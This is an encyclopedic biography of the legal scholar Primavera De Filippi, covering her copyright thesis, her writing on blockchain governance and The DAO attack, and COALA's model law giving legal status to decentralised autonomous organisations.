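# Primavera De Filippi: legal scholar, CNRS researcher and blockchain artist

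## Education, research posts and public work

Primavera De Filippi is a legal scholar and artist who works in Paris. She studies what happens to law when software takes over part of its work, such as controlling who may copy a file or receive a payment. Her early writing was mostly about copyright, open data and cloud computing. From 2014 she focused increasingly on blockchains, the shared digital records behind Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies. She is best known for two books on the subject, *Blockchain and the Law* (2018), written with the American law professor Aaron Wright, and *Blockchain Governance* (2024), written with Wessel Reijers and Morshed Mannan. As an artist she makes the Plantoids, plant-like metal sculptures that collect cryptocurrency.

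De Filippi is a research director at the Centre national de la recherche scientifique (CNRS), France's national research organisation, and a faculty associate at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society. Her Berkman Klein profile lists both titles, and so did the organisers of DWeb Camp, a meeting on decentralised alternatives to today's web, when she spoke there in July 2026.

A third affiliation, a visiting fellowship at the European University Institute in Florence, may have lapsed. It appears in undated biographies from the University of Geneva and *Internet Policy Review*, a journal she has often written for, but Harvard and DWeb Camp leave it out. metaLAB, another Harvard group, now lists her among its alumni.

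### From economics to copyright

De Filippi took her first degree and a master's in economics and management at Bocconi University in Milan, then moved into law with a master's in intellectual property at Queen Mary University of London. Her doctorate in law is from the European University Institute (EUI), a postgraduate university in Florence set up by European states. Her career has been in French public research, although none of these is a French law degree.

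As a doctoral student she also spent time in the United States, at the University at Buffalo with the philosopher Barry Smith and at Berkeley with the copyright scholar Molly Shaffer Van Houweling. Smith works on ontology, the study of what kinds of things exist and how to classify them, and her thesis relies heavily on such analysis. Van Houweling sat on the examining board with Hans-W. Micklitz of the EUI, Maurizio Borghi of Brunel University and the supervisor, Giovanni Sartor. Some biographies date the doctorate to 2006–2010, but according to the EUI's catalogue the defence took place on 18 October 2011.

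In the thesis *Copyright in the digital environment* (2011), De Filippi starts by observing that physical limits on copying used to help enforce copyright. Pirating a novel required a press, paper and a means of distribution, which prevented much infringement without court action. Digital files removed that obstacle. Authors could now reach the public cheaply, but the public could copy their work just as easily, and copyright law, which legislators had designed for physical objects, did not fit the new medium.

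Rightsholders filled the gap with private rules. Some wrote restrictive licences and backed them with technical locks, software that prevents a buyer from copying a file or opening it on another machine. Others adopted permissive licences such as Creative Commons, standard terms that give everyone advance permission to copy and share a work. In De Filippi's reading, both groups were adjusting the legal and technical properties of digital copies until the work suited its medium again. The first group made a file behave more like a book, while the second gave up some of the protection that the law grants by default.

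To work out what a copy is, De Filippi borrowed two classification schemes from outside law. Librarians use the Functional Requirements for Bibliographic Records to distinguish a work, a particular text or translation of it, an edition of that text, and a single volume on the shelf. The Information Artifact Ontology similarly classifies documents, data and other carriers of information. After analyzing copyright's concepts with both, she concluded that a physical copy is a token, meaning one particular thing, while a digital copy is a class, which can have any number of instances.

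If a reader buys the same novel as a paperback and an e-book, she can count her paper copies because each is a separate object that is in one place at a time. The e-book is stored as the same sequence of bits on her phone, tablet and laptop, and nothing physical marks any one of them as the copy she paid for. Whether she has one copy or three depends on the licence, even though the files are identical either way. If the licence lets her read the book on up to five devices, the three files are instances of a single copy. If it covers only one device, the file on the tablet is a further copy that she had no permission to make.

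De Filippi summarised the reversal in a conference paper, *The Concept of a Digital Copy* (2012), arguing that in the physical world the copy determines the scope of the licence, while in the digital world the licence determines the scope of the copy. This is a persuasive account of how e-books and software reach their buyers, but it does not follow that the licence should decide what a copy is. A legislature could define a digital copy by statute, per reader or per device, and take the decision away from publishers. Where no legislature has done so, whoever drafts the licence also decides what the customer has bought, and the customer can only accept the terms or go without. One part of the paper is headed "Changing the Rules without Changing the Law", which would also describe much of her later writing.

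### Paris: CERSA and the CNRS

In 2010, a year before defending her thesis, De Filippi became a postdoctoral researcher at CERSA, a centre for research on public administration and politics that belongs to the CNRS and Université Paris II. She worked there with Danièle Bourcier, and the two published together for years. Several of their articles concern open data, the datasets that public bodies release for anyone to reuse. Others deal with automatic rules, a recurring theme of her thesis. They wrote a chapter on HADOPI, the French authority that sent warnings to people whose internet connections had been used for illegal downloading, under a scheme of escalating penalties nicknamed "three strikes". In 2018 they asked whether algorithms had become the ordinary language of public administration.

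The CNRS gave her a permanent post in 2017, but directories disagree about her exact title since then. In its *Guide candidat concours chercheurs 2025* (2024), the CNRS divides its permanent researchers, who are civil servants, into two grades: *chargé de recherche* and, above it, *directeur de recherche*. Its English-language *Guide concours chercheurs 2023* translates these as "researchers" and "senior researchers", so a research director holds a senior rank but does not necessarily direct anything.

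Candidates for the higher grade must compete for it. A single jury, chaired by the CNRS president, decides admissions for all the organisation's institutes, according to the recruitment page *External competitions for researchers (M/F)*. In a written answer to the Assemblée nationale during the 2012–2017 parliament, the government said that a *chargé de recherche* needed at least three years' service in that grade to apply. If that rule still held, someone whose service began in 2017 could have applied from 2020.

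Biographies of De Filippi differ on her research rank. The organisers of the MyData 2020 conference called her a "Permanent Researcher", while Harvard's profile, which includes her 2024 book, lists her as "Research Director". She was most likely promoted between the two. Univ-droit, a French directory of legal academics, still lists her as *chargé de recherche*, although its bibliography for her runs to 2026. Probably somebody updated the publications but not the job title, since Harvard, Geneva, *Internet Policy Review* and DWeb Camp all give the higher rank.

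She was also a visiting researcher at the Institute for Technology & Society in Rio de Janeiro in 2014, and at both the WZB Berlin Social Science Center and the EUI, her old university, in 2017. In 2019 the European Research Council awarded her a grant, which MyData put at €2 million, to study blockchain governance.

### Open culture

De Filippi became involved in promoting Creative Commons while she was finishing a thesis that treated it as one of two rival answers to digital copying. By 2011 she was a legal expert for Creative Commons France. She also coordinated the public domain working group at the Open Knowledge Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns for free access to information, from 2010, and helped start the foundation's French chapter in 2012.

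The working group's main practical product was a set of Public Domain Calculators. Copyright in a book or recording expires at different times in different countries, depending on factors such as when the author died and the kind of work. The calculators were a small, early example of rewriting legal rules like these as code. De Filippi also co-founded the Communia association, which defends the digital public domain, and was listed as one of its administrators by the Barcelona cultural centre CCCB (2014).

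These commitments put her on one side of the copyright debate, which is relevant when reading her early work. Her thesis is more even-handed than her affiliations might suggest, since its central claim about digital copies applies equally to restrictive and permissive e-book licences.

### Harvard and the turn to Ethereum

De Filippi went to Harvard in 2013 as a fellow of what was then called the Berkman Center. The CCCB describes her topic there as "governance by design" in distributed online systems, or how the technical structure of a service determines what its users can do. According to a biography from the same period for Digitally Connected, she was looking for ways to combine code, contracts and social norms so that decentralised systems could spread while respecting civil liberties and the law.

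De Filippi's interest in decentralisation had grown out of her work on cloud computing. Someone who keeps photographs and letters on a company's servers depends on that company's terms, its security and the laws of the country where it operates. She had been writing about this dependence since 2012, in articles on "data sovereignty", the trade-off between comfort and autonomy, and what American law meant for the privacy of Europeans. Peer-to-peer systems, in which users' computers communicate directly, offered a possible way to avoid it. By 2014 the most talked-about systems of this kind were Bitcoin and Ethereum, a project the programmer Vitalik Buterin had proposed in late 2013.

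Both rest on a blockchain, a shared record that no party can alter alone. Many computers each store a copy. New entries, such as "Anna pays Ben two coins", are grouped into blocks, and the computers use a common procedure to agree on which block comes next. Every block also contains a short digital fingerprint of the block before it. If Anna later erases her payment from her own copy, the fingerprint no longer matches, every later block also fails the check, and the other computers reject her version. To change the shared record, she would have to get a large part of the network to cooperate or overpower it.

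Bitcoin uses such a record mainly to track who owns which coins. Buterin's idea was to let it run programs of any kind. A smart contract is a program that sits on a blockchain and carries out its instructions, such as payments, once certain conditions hold. Suppose a filmmaker wants to raise 10,000 coins by the end of June. She publishes a smart contract that pays her if contributions reach 10,000 by that date and refunds everyone if they fall short. Contributors send their coins to the program, so no bank or trustee handles the money. Unless she has included a way to intervene, nobody can do so, even if she mistyped the target as 100,000.

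If the contributors decide to stay together, they can leave a common fund in a smart contract, give each member a vote and have the program pay for any project that a majority approves. They then have a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a group that coordinates and governs itself through smart contracts, often by members' votes. A DAO can control a lot of money without a director, an office or an entry in any company register, so an unpaid supplier may struggle to work out whom to sue.

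De Filippi took up these systems very early. In March 2014 she published an article in *Wired* called "Tomorrow's Apps Will Come From Brilliant (And Risky) Bitcoin Code". On 15 April she gave a talk at the Berkman Center called "Ethereum: Freenet or Skynet?" The title refers to Freenet, a network for publishing without censorship, and Skynet, the computer system that turns against humanity in the *Terminator* films. The centre's announcement raised the possibility that an autonomous, decentralised society might come about through "the tyranny of code". Ethereum did not begin running until July 2015, more than a year later, so the talk was speculative. But it shows that she had doubts about government by software from the start, before the first scandals.

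Harvard made her a faculty associate in 2015. By then she was active in the Internet Governance Forum, a United Nations meeting where governments, companies and campaigners discuss internet policy without making binding rules. According to the arts wiki Monoskop, she was a founder of the forum's coalition on network neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. She also co-founded its coalition on the responsibilities of online platforms and its blockchain coalition, known as COALA. She was a founding member of the World Economic Forum's council on blockchain and joined the Information and Democracy Commission that Reporters Without Borders launched in 2018.

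At DWeb Camp on 11 July 2026, she returned to the problem of her thesis in a twenty-minute talk on "data streaming". Under this arrangement, AI systems would receive creators' work as a live feed with rights management, a record of each use and payment built in.

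## Her work on law, computer code and blockchain governance

De Filippi's main claim about blockchains is that software can enforce a rule, but people still have to choose the rule, change it and decide what to do when it produces a result nobody wanted. She developed this argument over about ten years, mostly with Aaron Wright, Samer Hassan, Wessel Reijers and Morshed Mannan. Her work with Wright was mainly about how hard it would be for states to control blockchains. Her later work is more about who controls them from inside.

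### Lex cryptographia

Wright and De Filippi coined the term lex cryptographia in *Decentralized Blockchain Technology and the Rise of Lex Cryptographia* (2015), four months before Ethereum began running. The term means rules that smart contracts and DAOs administer. The article has been downloaded nearly 35,000 times from the research site SSRN.

The name "lex cryptographia" is modelled on lex mercatoria, the customs that merchants developed for trading across borders, and lex informatica, the legal scholar Joel Reidenberg's term for rules that network technology imposes on its users. *Blockchains and the Emergence of a Lex Cryptographia* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2016) explains the idea that blockchains may produce their own legal order, as international trade and the internet did.

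Wright and De Filippi thought states would find this order harder to control because it could do without intermediaries. Someone who wants to stop a payment through PayPal can get a court order against PayPal. A smart contract can run without such a company, on computers in many countries at once. Wright and De Filippi argued that if governments could no longer work through intermediaries, they would have to find new ways to regulate.

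In *Blockchain and the Law* (2018), De Filippi and Wright extended the argument to finance, public records, companies and connected devices, and called for the law to adapt. They stressed that the same properties can help or harm. A record that nobody can quietly alter could protect land titles from corrupt officials but also keep unlawful material permanently available. Start-ups could raise money by selling tokens directly to the public, and De Filippi and Wright warned that blockchains could "do to securities law what the Internet did to copyright law".

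Near the end of the book they turn to the places where a state can still intervene. Quintais, Bodó and colleagues (2019), in *Blockchain and the Law: A Critical Evaluation*, a long review by four researchers at the University of Amsterdam, go through them. A government can:

- punish the people who use a blockchain illegally, if it can identify them
- regulate the networks and internet providers that carry the traffic
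- regulate specialised businesses, such as the exchanges where people swap cryptocurrency for ordinary money
- put duties on miners, the operators whose computers process transactions and add new blocks
- regulate hardware manufacturers
- regulate the code itself, for example by requiring certification or a back door

De Filippi and Wright also considered less direct methods, drawing on the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, who holds that law, markets, social norms and technical design all constrain people. A state could buy or sell a cryptocurrency to change the cost of using the system, or try to influence the developers who maintain it.

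### Why good faith is hard to program

With Hassan, a computer scientist at the Universidad Complutense de Madrid, De Filippi asked what would happen to law if people wrote more of it as software. Their paper *Blockchain Technology as a Regulatory Technology* (2016) divides the recent history of law and technology into four phases. Publishers and public bodies first put statutes and judgments into databases. Officials and businesses then began to use software in making decisions, such as tax assessments and credit scores. In the third phase, software started to enforce rules directly, which Lessig summed up as "code is law". In the fourth, which was just beginning when they wrote, people draft rules as code from the start, so a smart contract may be the only version of an agreement.

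Problems had already appeared in the third phase. The technical locks that De Filippi discussed in her thesis stop illegal copying in advance, whereas a court can only punish it afterwards. But copyright law permits some copying, for instance for teaching or parody. The software can rarely detect who is copying or why, so it blocks permitted uses too. Smart contracts raise the same problem for contract law. A judge can refuse to enforce a bargain that one side made under coercion, or one with grossly unfair terms, but a smart contract will carry it out anyway.

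In their book, De Filippi and Wright give good faith as an example of an obligation too open-ended to code easily. Suppose a bakery orders flour for the first of each month. A smart contract pays the mill when a sensor records the delivery, and takes a penalty from the mill's deposit if the flour is late. One month a flood closes the road. The mill warns the bakery a day ahead and offers to send flour from another supplier. The price of flour has just fallen, so the bakery refuses, collects the penalty and buys more cheaply elsewhere.

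The program has worked correctly, but a judge would probably want to know about the warning, the refused offer and the bakery's motives. American commercial law defines good faith as honesty and following reasonable commercial standards of fair dealing, and the bakery may well have fallen short of that.

A programmer could add exceptions for floods, strikes and burst tyres. But a good-faith requirement is meant to cover situations the parties did not foresee, and a program needs its conditions in advance, so any list the programmer writes will be narrower than the standard. She could instead have an outside person tell the program whether the bakery behaved fairly. Programmers call such a source of outside information an oracle. This might work well, but the bakery and the mill would then depend on the oracle's judgment, much as they would on a judge's.

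The book's solution is a hybrid agreement, in which the parties put mechanical terms, such as payment on delivery, into a smart contract and leave good faith to an ordinary written contract that refers to the code. This is sensible, although it means giving up the hope of doing without courts.

De Filippi and Hassan also worried that code would influence how laws are written. If machines are going to enforce a rule, lawyers and legislators may write it to suit the machines, with more precise wording and less room for judgment. Software developers would then settle questions that a parliament ought to debate. They assert that legal drafting was already changing in this way but give little evidence for it. Their warning about connected devices is more convincing. A lock that opens only with a valid digital key will stay shut in a fire unless its designer planned for that.

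### The DAO

The DAO, named after the general term "decentralized autonomous organization", was an investment fund that ran on Ethereum. Members bought tokens with ether, Ethereum's currency, and voted on which projects to finance. The fund raised more than $150 million in May 2016. In June an attacker took more than $60 million, about a third of its value, according to Morris's *Blockchain-based Venture Capital Fund Hacked for $60 Million* (2016). The program had worked as written, and the Ethereum community had to decide what to do about it.

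The weakness was in the procedure for leaving, which let members who disagreed with the majority move their share of the money into a new fund. The program sent the money before reducing the member's balance, so the attacker wrote a program that repeatedly asked for the same share before the balance changed. In an open letter, someone claiming to be the attacker called this a legitimate use of a feature in the code. People who believed that the code was the whole agreement had trouble explaining why it was theft.

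The rules of The DAO kept the money in the attacker's new fund for several weeks, so the community had time to argue. One proposal was for miners to refuse any transaction that touched this fund. In *The DAO*, David Gerard, a critic of cryptocurrencies, explains the proposal's flaw. Miners would have had to run a complicated program to find out whether it reached the fund, so anyone could have overloaded Ethereum with demanding computations that did so.

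Supporters of a more drastic rescue wanted to change Ethereum itself. The community gauged opinion through Twitter polls, online discussions and votes weighted by how much ether each voter held. On 20 July the Ethereum Foundation, the organisation behind the software, released a change that reversed the attack and let investors recover their money. Gerard points out that several of the foundation's leading figures were curators of The DAO or had invested heavily in it. Some users rejected the change and kept using the old record, which still exists as Ethereum Classic.

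De Filippi wrote about the attack in *Vice* on 11 July, nine days before the reversal, under the headline "A $50M Hack Tests the Values of Communities Run by Code". Her lower figure of $50M probably reflects the fall in the price of ether after the attack. The headline presents the choice as one about values, and the code could not make that choice for the community.

Two years later she returned to the case with Reijers and others in *Now the Code Runs Itself* (2018). They distinguish on-chain governance, the rules and decision procedures built into a blockchain, from off-chain governance, which takes place outside it. The DAO had elaborate on-chain rules for voting on investments. When those rules failed, developers, miners and investors settled the matter off-chain, through arguments and personal influence. Ethereum officially had no ruler, but a few people had enough influence to act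 like one. De Filippi and her co-authors later compared this to a state of exception, an emergency in which a ruler suspends the normal rules.

The DAO strongly supports her position, but it was an unusual case. Ethereum was less than a year old at the time of the attack, and a large share of its users had money at stake. In 2017 a user accidentally froze about half a million ether in wallets made by the company Parity, and the community declined to change Ethereum to release it. Leaving the code alone was also an off-chain decision, since people had already shown that they could intervene.

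### Trust and confidence

De Filippi, Mannan and Reijers (2020) argue in *Blockchain as a confidence machine* that it is misleading to call blockchains "trustless". Enthusiasts often use the term because users do not have to rely on a bank or any other central authority. The paper draws on the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann's distinction between trust and confidence. Trusting someone means choosing to depend on them while knowing that they could let you down. Confidence means expecting something to work as usual, without thinking much about the risk.

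In a later article they illustrate the difference with a babysitter and a cash machine. Parents who hire a babysitter have judged her character and know they are taking a risk. If she turns out to be careless, they may blame themselves for choosing her. Someone withdrawing cash relies on the banking system, usually without thinking about any particular banker, and blames the bank if the machine fails.

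A blockchain is designed to produce confidence. Its cryptography can be analyzed mathematically, its software is usually public, and miners normally earn more by following the rules than by breaking them. Anyone can look up how many new bitcoins the program will release and roughly when, whereas a central bank can decide how much money to create.

This confidence still depends on trusting people, even if many users never think about them. De Filippi and colleagues name four groups:

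- large businesses, such as exchanges and mining pools, in which miners combine their computing power
- the core developers, who decide which changes to the software to accept
- people who hold the currency or its tokens, and who may have a say in those changes
- regulators, who can make a system easier or harder to use

In September 2019 the three largest mining pools on Bitcoin controlled nearly half of its computing power. Ethereum also relied on miners then, and its two largest pools controlled nearly half of its power. The paper also describes an incident from 2013, when two versions of the Bitcoin software disagreed and the shared record split in two. The largest pools ended the split by agreeing to return to the older version. In effect they repaired the system with a 51% attack, the best-known threat to Bitcoin, in which whoever controls a majority of the computing power overrides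 everyone else.

The authors conclude that most blockchain systems are much more centralised than they look. People with the most computing power or tokens dominate the on-chain rules, and a small group of technical experts dominates the off-chain discussions. They recommend borrowing safeguards from constitutional law, such as separation of powers and rules on conflicts of interest. One model is ICANN, which manages internet domain names. Since 2016, a body representing its stakeholders has been able to remove directors and reject changes to its bylaws. But ICANN is a corporation with a board, whereas nobody has the authority to impose a constitution on Bitcoin. The authors leave open how Bitcoin's users might adopt one.

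The distinction is useful, but it makes the phrase "confidence machine" less reassuring than it sounds. Confidence in this sense is a state of mind and can be mistaken, so a system that stops its users from thinking about risk does not necessarily make them safer. Many investors in The DAO probably felt confident until the day of the attack.

### BlockchainGov and the return of the state

In 2019, De Filippi won a European Research Council grant that funds BlockchainGov, her project on how blockchain communities govern themselves and how the law should treat them. Its researchers have done field studies of two communities with different voting systems. Proof of Humanity, a register of verified people, gives each person one vote, while Decentraland, a virtual world, gives more votes to users who own more of its currency and land.

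De Filippi, Reijers and Mannan also wrote *Blockchain Governance* (2024), a short introduction for general readers. The following year they edited a special issue of *Regulation & Governance*, which the same grant supported. Its opening article, *How to Govern the Confidence Machine?* (De Filippi, Mannan and Reijers, 2025), places blockchains in a longer history of the web. On the early web, strangers had little reason to trust one another. Companies such as Facebook offered to police their own platforms, which meant that users had to trust the companies. Blockchains were supposed to remove that need, but De Filippi and her co-authors argue that users now have to trust the people who run and develop the networks instead.

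They also report how states have responded since 2018. The European Union's regulation on crypto-assets (MiCA) mostly targets identifiable businesses such as exchanges, one of the points of control that De Filippi and Wright had listed. It excludes services that are fully decentralised and have no intermediary. So the book was right about where regulators would find it easiest to act and where they would struggle.

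Two disputes show how difficult the remaining cases are. Craig Wright, an Australian who claimed to have invented Bitcoin (and is no relation of De Filippi's co-author), said that thieves had taken bitcoins worth £3 billion from his company, Tulip Trading. He argued that Bitcoin's core developers had a legal duty to write a software patch that would let him recover the coins. England's High Court rejected the idea, reasoning that owners could not realistically be said to entrust their property to a changing and unidentified group of developers. The Court of Appeal thought such a duty was at least arguable, since only the developers could fix the software. The judges disagreed about whether users of a supposedly trustless system are trusting its developers, a question De Filippi and her colleagues had raised in 2020.

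The other dispute concerned Tornado Cash, a set of smart contracts that hides where cryptocurrency came from. After allegations that North Korean hackers were using it, the US government sanctioned the contracts' addresses. A US appeals court ruled in November 2024 that the Treasury had no power to sanction contracts that nobody owns or can alter, and the Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

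### Criticism and later revisions

The Amsterdam reviewers called *Blockchain and the Law* a "heroic first step" but had serious objections. They thought De Filippi and Wright spent most of the book describing blockchains as difficult or impossible to regulate, then gave a convincing account of how states could regulate them. This criticism is only partly fair, since regulating something can be difficult but still possible. But if governments can control blockchains through exchanges and internet providers, many of the benefits and dangers described in the earlier chapters become less likely.

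Quintais and colleagues' deeper criticism is that the book treats law and code as rivals. They think the more important conflict is between rules that private groups make for themselves and rules that come from democratic institutions. Law and technology also depend on each other. A blockchain may record that Anna owns a house, but if Ben is living there and refuses to leave, she needs a court and perhaps a bailiff. The reviewers wrote that the book assumes the record will match reality.

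The reviewers also found it too American and too speculative. It hardly mentions European data protection law, although a permanent public record is an obvious problem for privacy. It covers the economic incentives that make cheating on a blockchain expensive in a single footnote, though the reviewers considered these incentives central to how the technology works.

De Filippi's later work answers much of this, though she does not present it as a reply. The 2020 article treats economic incentives as a main source of confidence and discusses the people behind the code at length. The 2025 article discusses European regulation and English case law, and it criticises early writing on blockchains for assuming that technology would determine what happened to society. Balázs Bodó, one of the reviewers, has since co-written an article with De Filippi for the special issue. They argue that where identifiable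 people manage a blockchain service, the law need not treat them differently from traditional intermediaries.

In *When the Artwork Hires the Artist*, a 2026 interview with Anika Meier for the magazine *Sleek*, De Filippi summarised her position: "Governance isn't eliminated. It's displaced into new places." Her example was voting by token, in which anyone with enough money can buy power. Because users can stay anonymous, one person can also spread tokens over several identities, and the others may not realise that somebody is in control. She said that groups could instead give influence to people with good judgment, but they would first have to agree on who was qualified to recognise it.

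## COALA and legal status for organisations run by software

A supplier whose customer is a DAO may not know whom to sue if it isn't paid. De Filippi has worked on this problem mainly through COALA, the Coalition of Automated Legal Applications. COALA has proposed a model law, a draft statute that has no force until a legislature enacts it.

### A coalition without legislative power

COALA's connection to the United Nations gives it no official authority. At the Internet Governance Forum, people from governments, companies, universities and campaign groups can form "dynamic coalitions", which each work on one subject between the forum's yearly meetings. Like the forum, these coalitions cannot make law. Biographies call De Filippi both COALA's founder and its co-founder. "Co-founder" is safer, since COALA's main publications are joint work.

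One of these, *Regulatory Framework for Token Sales* (2018), surveys the laws that apply in different countries when a start-up sells tokens to the public. De Filippi wrote it with Constance Choi and three others, according to Univ-droit. The model law followed in 2021, after about two years of drafting. De Filippi, Morshed Mannan and other COALA members presented it to the forum's blockchain coalition in November 2022, according to the IGF (2022) transcript.

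### What counts as a DAO

In *Decentralized Autonomous Organization*, a glossary entry for *Internet Policy Review*, Hassan and De Filippi (2021) define a DAO as a "blockchain-based system that enables people to coordinate and govern themselves" through self-executing rules. Its governance must also be "independent from central control". By this definition, a DAO involves a group of people, and a program that one person controls is not a DAO, even if all its work is automatic.

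*Model Law for Decentralized Autonomous Organizations (DAOs)* (Choi, De Filippi and colleagues, 2021) sets a looser test, which requires governance to be decentralised in its technical design but not necessarily in practice. A smart contract controlled by a single private key fails, even if the person with the key always follows a vote held elsewhere. A contract that gives votes to token holders will probably pass, even if a single investor could acquire most of the tokens.

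This is practical, because a court can examine a program more easily than it can find out who owns the tokens at a hundred anonymous addresses. But De Filippi's own work on token voting suggests that one person may control such a DAO without the other members knowing. That DAO would get the same legal status as one whose members share power.

### A substitute for registration

Most DAOs have never registered anywhere. Choi and colleagues call them "alegal", the legal philosopher Hans Lindahl's term for conduct that the law has not yet classified as legal or illegal. A DAO could set up a company to act for it, but its members would then have to fit a group spread across many countries into one country's company law. In *COALA Workshop*, at the Ethereum conference Devcon 5 in 2019, Choi and Das Gupta had said they wanted governments to recognise existing DAOs that offered some minimum guarantees,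 instead of inventing a new type of company for them.

The legal technique came partly from electronic commerce. Many laws treat an electronic signature as equivalent to a handwritten one if it meets certain requirements. Lawyers call this functional equivalence. Choi and colleagues add what they call regulatory equivalence, which involves working out what a rule is for and then checking whether a technology achieves the same purpose in another way. They apply this to several requirements of company law:

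| Requirement for a company | Purpose | Substitute for a DAO |
|---|---|---|
| Entry in a company register | Public, reliable notice that the company exists | A smart contract on a public blockchain, at an address the DAO announces |
| Registered office | A place to send legal documents, and a guide to which law applies | A public contact channel and a stated procedure for disputes |
| Minimum starting capital | A sign that the company can pay its debts | Funds and transactions that anyone can inspect |
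| Articles of association | Rules for running the company | By-laws in plain language alongside the code |

The substitute for minimum capital is fairly convincing, since several countries no longer require it of private companies and the sum paid in at the start is a poor guide to what a company has left. The substitute for registration is less complete. A company register usually names at least one director, whereas the drafters wanted to let people in DAOs remain pseudonymous. A supplier could see how many coins a DAO holds without learning who any of its members are.

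To gain legal personality, a DAO must meet eleven conditions. It must:

- run on a permissionless blockchain, which anyone can use and help maintain
- have a unique public address where anyone can follow its activity
- publish all its code as open source
- put the code through quality assurance, such as a professional security audit and a public reward for finding bugs
- provide an interface on which a layperson can follow its transactions and see any limits on withdrawing tokens
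- publish by-laws that a layperson can understand
- have technically decentralised governance
- have at least one member at all times
- give the public a way to contact it
- specify a procedure for disputes among its members and participants
- specify a procedure for suitable disputes with outsiders

A DAO needs no official approval if it meets the conditions and announces that it has. A state may appoint an authority to check on DAOs, but the scheme does not include registration.

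The DAO could then own property, make contracts, sue and be sued in its own name. If a member went bankrupt, her personal creditors could not seize the DAO's funds. Its developers would not owe fiduciary duties, meaning legal duties to act in someone else's interests, merely because they wrote or maintained the code. Courts could still impose such duties on someone who had behaved unconscionably. English judges later disagreed on a similar question about developers' duties in the Tulip Trading case.

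The model law also covers what happens to a DAO's property if a blockchain splits, as Ethereum did after the attack on The DAO. Each version of the blockchain then contains a copy of every DAO on it. Both copies can hold coins, but they cannot both own the same building. By default, the building goes to the copy on the version that more than half of the network's validators, the operators who check and add new blocks, accept.

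### Who bears a loss

Suppose fifty people run a DAO that lends out other people's savings for a fee. A thief exploits a bug and takes €5 million of the savers' money. The DAO has €1 million of its own, and the savers sue.

If the DAO has no legal status, a court may treat its members as a general partnership, a common default for people who run a business together without registering it. Each partner can be liable for the whole debt. The savers need to find only one member with enough money, perhaps Anna, who holds 2% of the votes and used her real name online. Once the DAO's funds are gone, she could owe the remaining €4 million. She would then have to find the other forty-nine members and ask them to contribute.

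Under the model law, the savers could claim against the DAO itself and collect its €1 million. Anna would lose no more than she had committed to the DAO. The savers would bear the other €4 million, though they could pursue the person who deployed or upgraded the faulty code if she had acted in bad faith or with gross negligence. Any member would also remain liable for her own wrongful acts.

The drafters tried to stop members from using limited liability to ignore the courts. If a court orders the DAO to hand over its €1 million and the members vote to refuse, those who voted against paying become liable in proportion to their voting rights. Anna would owe €20,000 if she voted to refuse, but members who abstained would owe nothing. If the refusers held 60% of the votes, the savers could recover only €600,000 from them, and would first have to identify them.

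Members might also be able to take the money out before any judgment. Choi and colleagues explain that company law usually prevents owners from withdrawing their share of the assets at will, which protects the company from forced liquidation. Yet they let each DAO's by-laws set the rules for members who leave, and they put no general limit on payments to members. The savers would have been warned, because the DAO's public interface must state whether members can redeem their tokens freely. The model law gives the savers no remedy, but ordinary business law might, since it fills gaps in the model law.

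Choi and colleagues defend limited liability partly on grounds of fairness. Without it, creditors of a DAO, which may have thousands of anonymous members, would go after whoever was rich or easy to reach. Members would also worry that others would sell tokens to people with no money, leaving the rest with more of the risk, and might have to insist on unanimous consent for every sale. Choi and colleagues suggest that DAOs could reassure outsiders with insurance or a reserve fund, but make both voluntary and admit that insurance was prohibitively expensive.

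The drafters rely on "participant beware" for people who choose to deal with a DAO. This is reasonable for a professional lender, who can read the accounts and charge more interest. It is harder on small savers, especially since the drafters concede that no dispute procedure run on a blockchain yet meets minimum standards of fairness. It gives no protection to people who never chose to deal with the DAO, such as a pedestrian knocked down by its delivery robot. Choi and colleagues reply that multinational corporations already shift risks onto others in this way, which is true but isn't a good reason to let DAOs do it too.

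### Utah and the United Nations

Utah is the clearest example of a legislature using the model law. People who had worked on the state's DAO Act, which the legislature passed on 1 March 2023, wrote in the National Law Review that it adopted a version of COALA's text. Two lawyers writing soon after the vote, Misthos and Bacina (2023), also trace the act's framework to COALA.

Utah borrowed much of COALA's design but dropped the part that mattered most to the drafters, which was legal status without registration. From January 2024, a DAO could become a limited liability decentralised autonomous organisation, or LLD, by registering with the state. The model law puts a DAO's by-laws first, but Utah Legislature's *Utah Code* (2023) puts the act above them.

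Wyoming already had its own DAO law when a submission from LexDAO (2022) cited COALA and urged a legislative committee there to adopt regulatory equivalence. This outside submission is evidence that the idea had reached lawmakers, but not that they accepted it.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), which drafts model laws for states, has also studied COALA's text. Its *Exploratory work on decentralized autonomous organizations* (2026) concludes that no jurisdiction has created a wholly new kind of legal person for DAOs. Legislatures have adapted companies, foundations and associations instead. In *Utah “DAOs” and Don’ts*, however, the law firm ArentFox Schiff calls Utah the first American state to make DAOs a distinct legal entity. The two descriptions can both be right, because the LLD has its own name and statute, but Utah's law of limited liability companies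 governs matters that the act and the by-laws don't cover.

Mariana de la Roche Wills, the consultant who prepared a longer review for UNCITRAL, praised COALA's work as rigorous but thought a UN text would have to be narrower, leaving each state to decide whether DAOs must register and concentrating on when one country should recognise what a DAO has done under another's rules. De la Roche Wills also wrote, incorrectly, that COALA had avoided defining DAOs as legal persons. Article 2 of the model law makes a qualifying DAO a legal entity separate from its members.

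UNCITRAL's outline includes exceptions to limited liability for fraud and abuse. COALA's summary also mentions fraud, but its article on liability contains no such exception. A UN model law is unlikely to arrive soon. The International and Comparative Law Research Center, a Russian institute that observed the commission's meeting in June and July 2026, reports in *Notes from UNCITRAL* (2026) that members favoured early international discussion of DAOs but put off work on the draft until they finish other digital projects.

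### Organisations of people and AI systems

Legal personality for a DAO differs from legal personality for an AI system because a DAO has members, who can vote, contribute money and, in some circumstances, become liable. An AI system with its own legal personality could own property and owe debts without having any members. A DAO might use such a system to choose investments, but the DAO would still be the legal entity.

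The model law requires a DAO to have at least one member, but that member may be a company or another DAO, so a DAO may have no human members. Utah is stricter about formation, requiring at least one natural person to form an LLD.

In 2026 De Filippi and Géraldine Aïdan, a French legal theorist, published a chapter titled "La blockchain est-elle une personne comme les autres ?" ("Is the blockchain a person like any other?") in the collection *L'autonomie en question*. Aïdan had previously written about whether the law can treat non-human entities as persons, and the two had worked together on AI and the inner life of human judges. The chapter's title refers to blockchains and should not be read as support for giving AI systems legal personality. A legal person does not need a mind; companies, for example, have none. Recognising one DAO as a legal person would not make the blockchain it runs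 on a person too, and that blockchain may carry many other DAOs.

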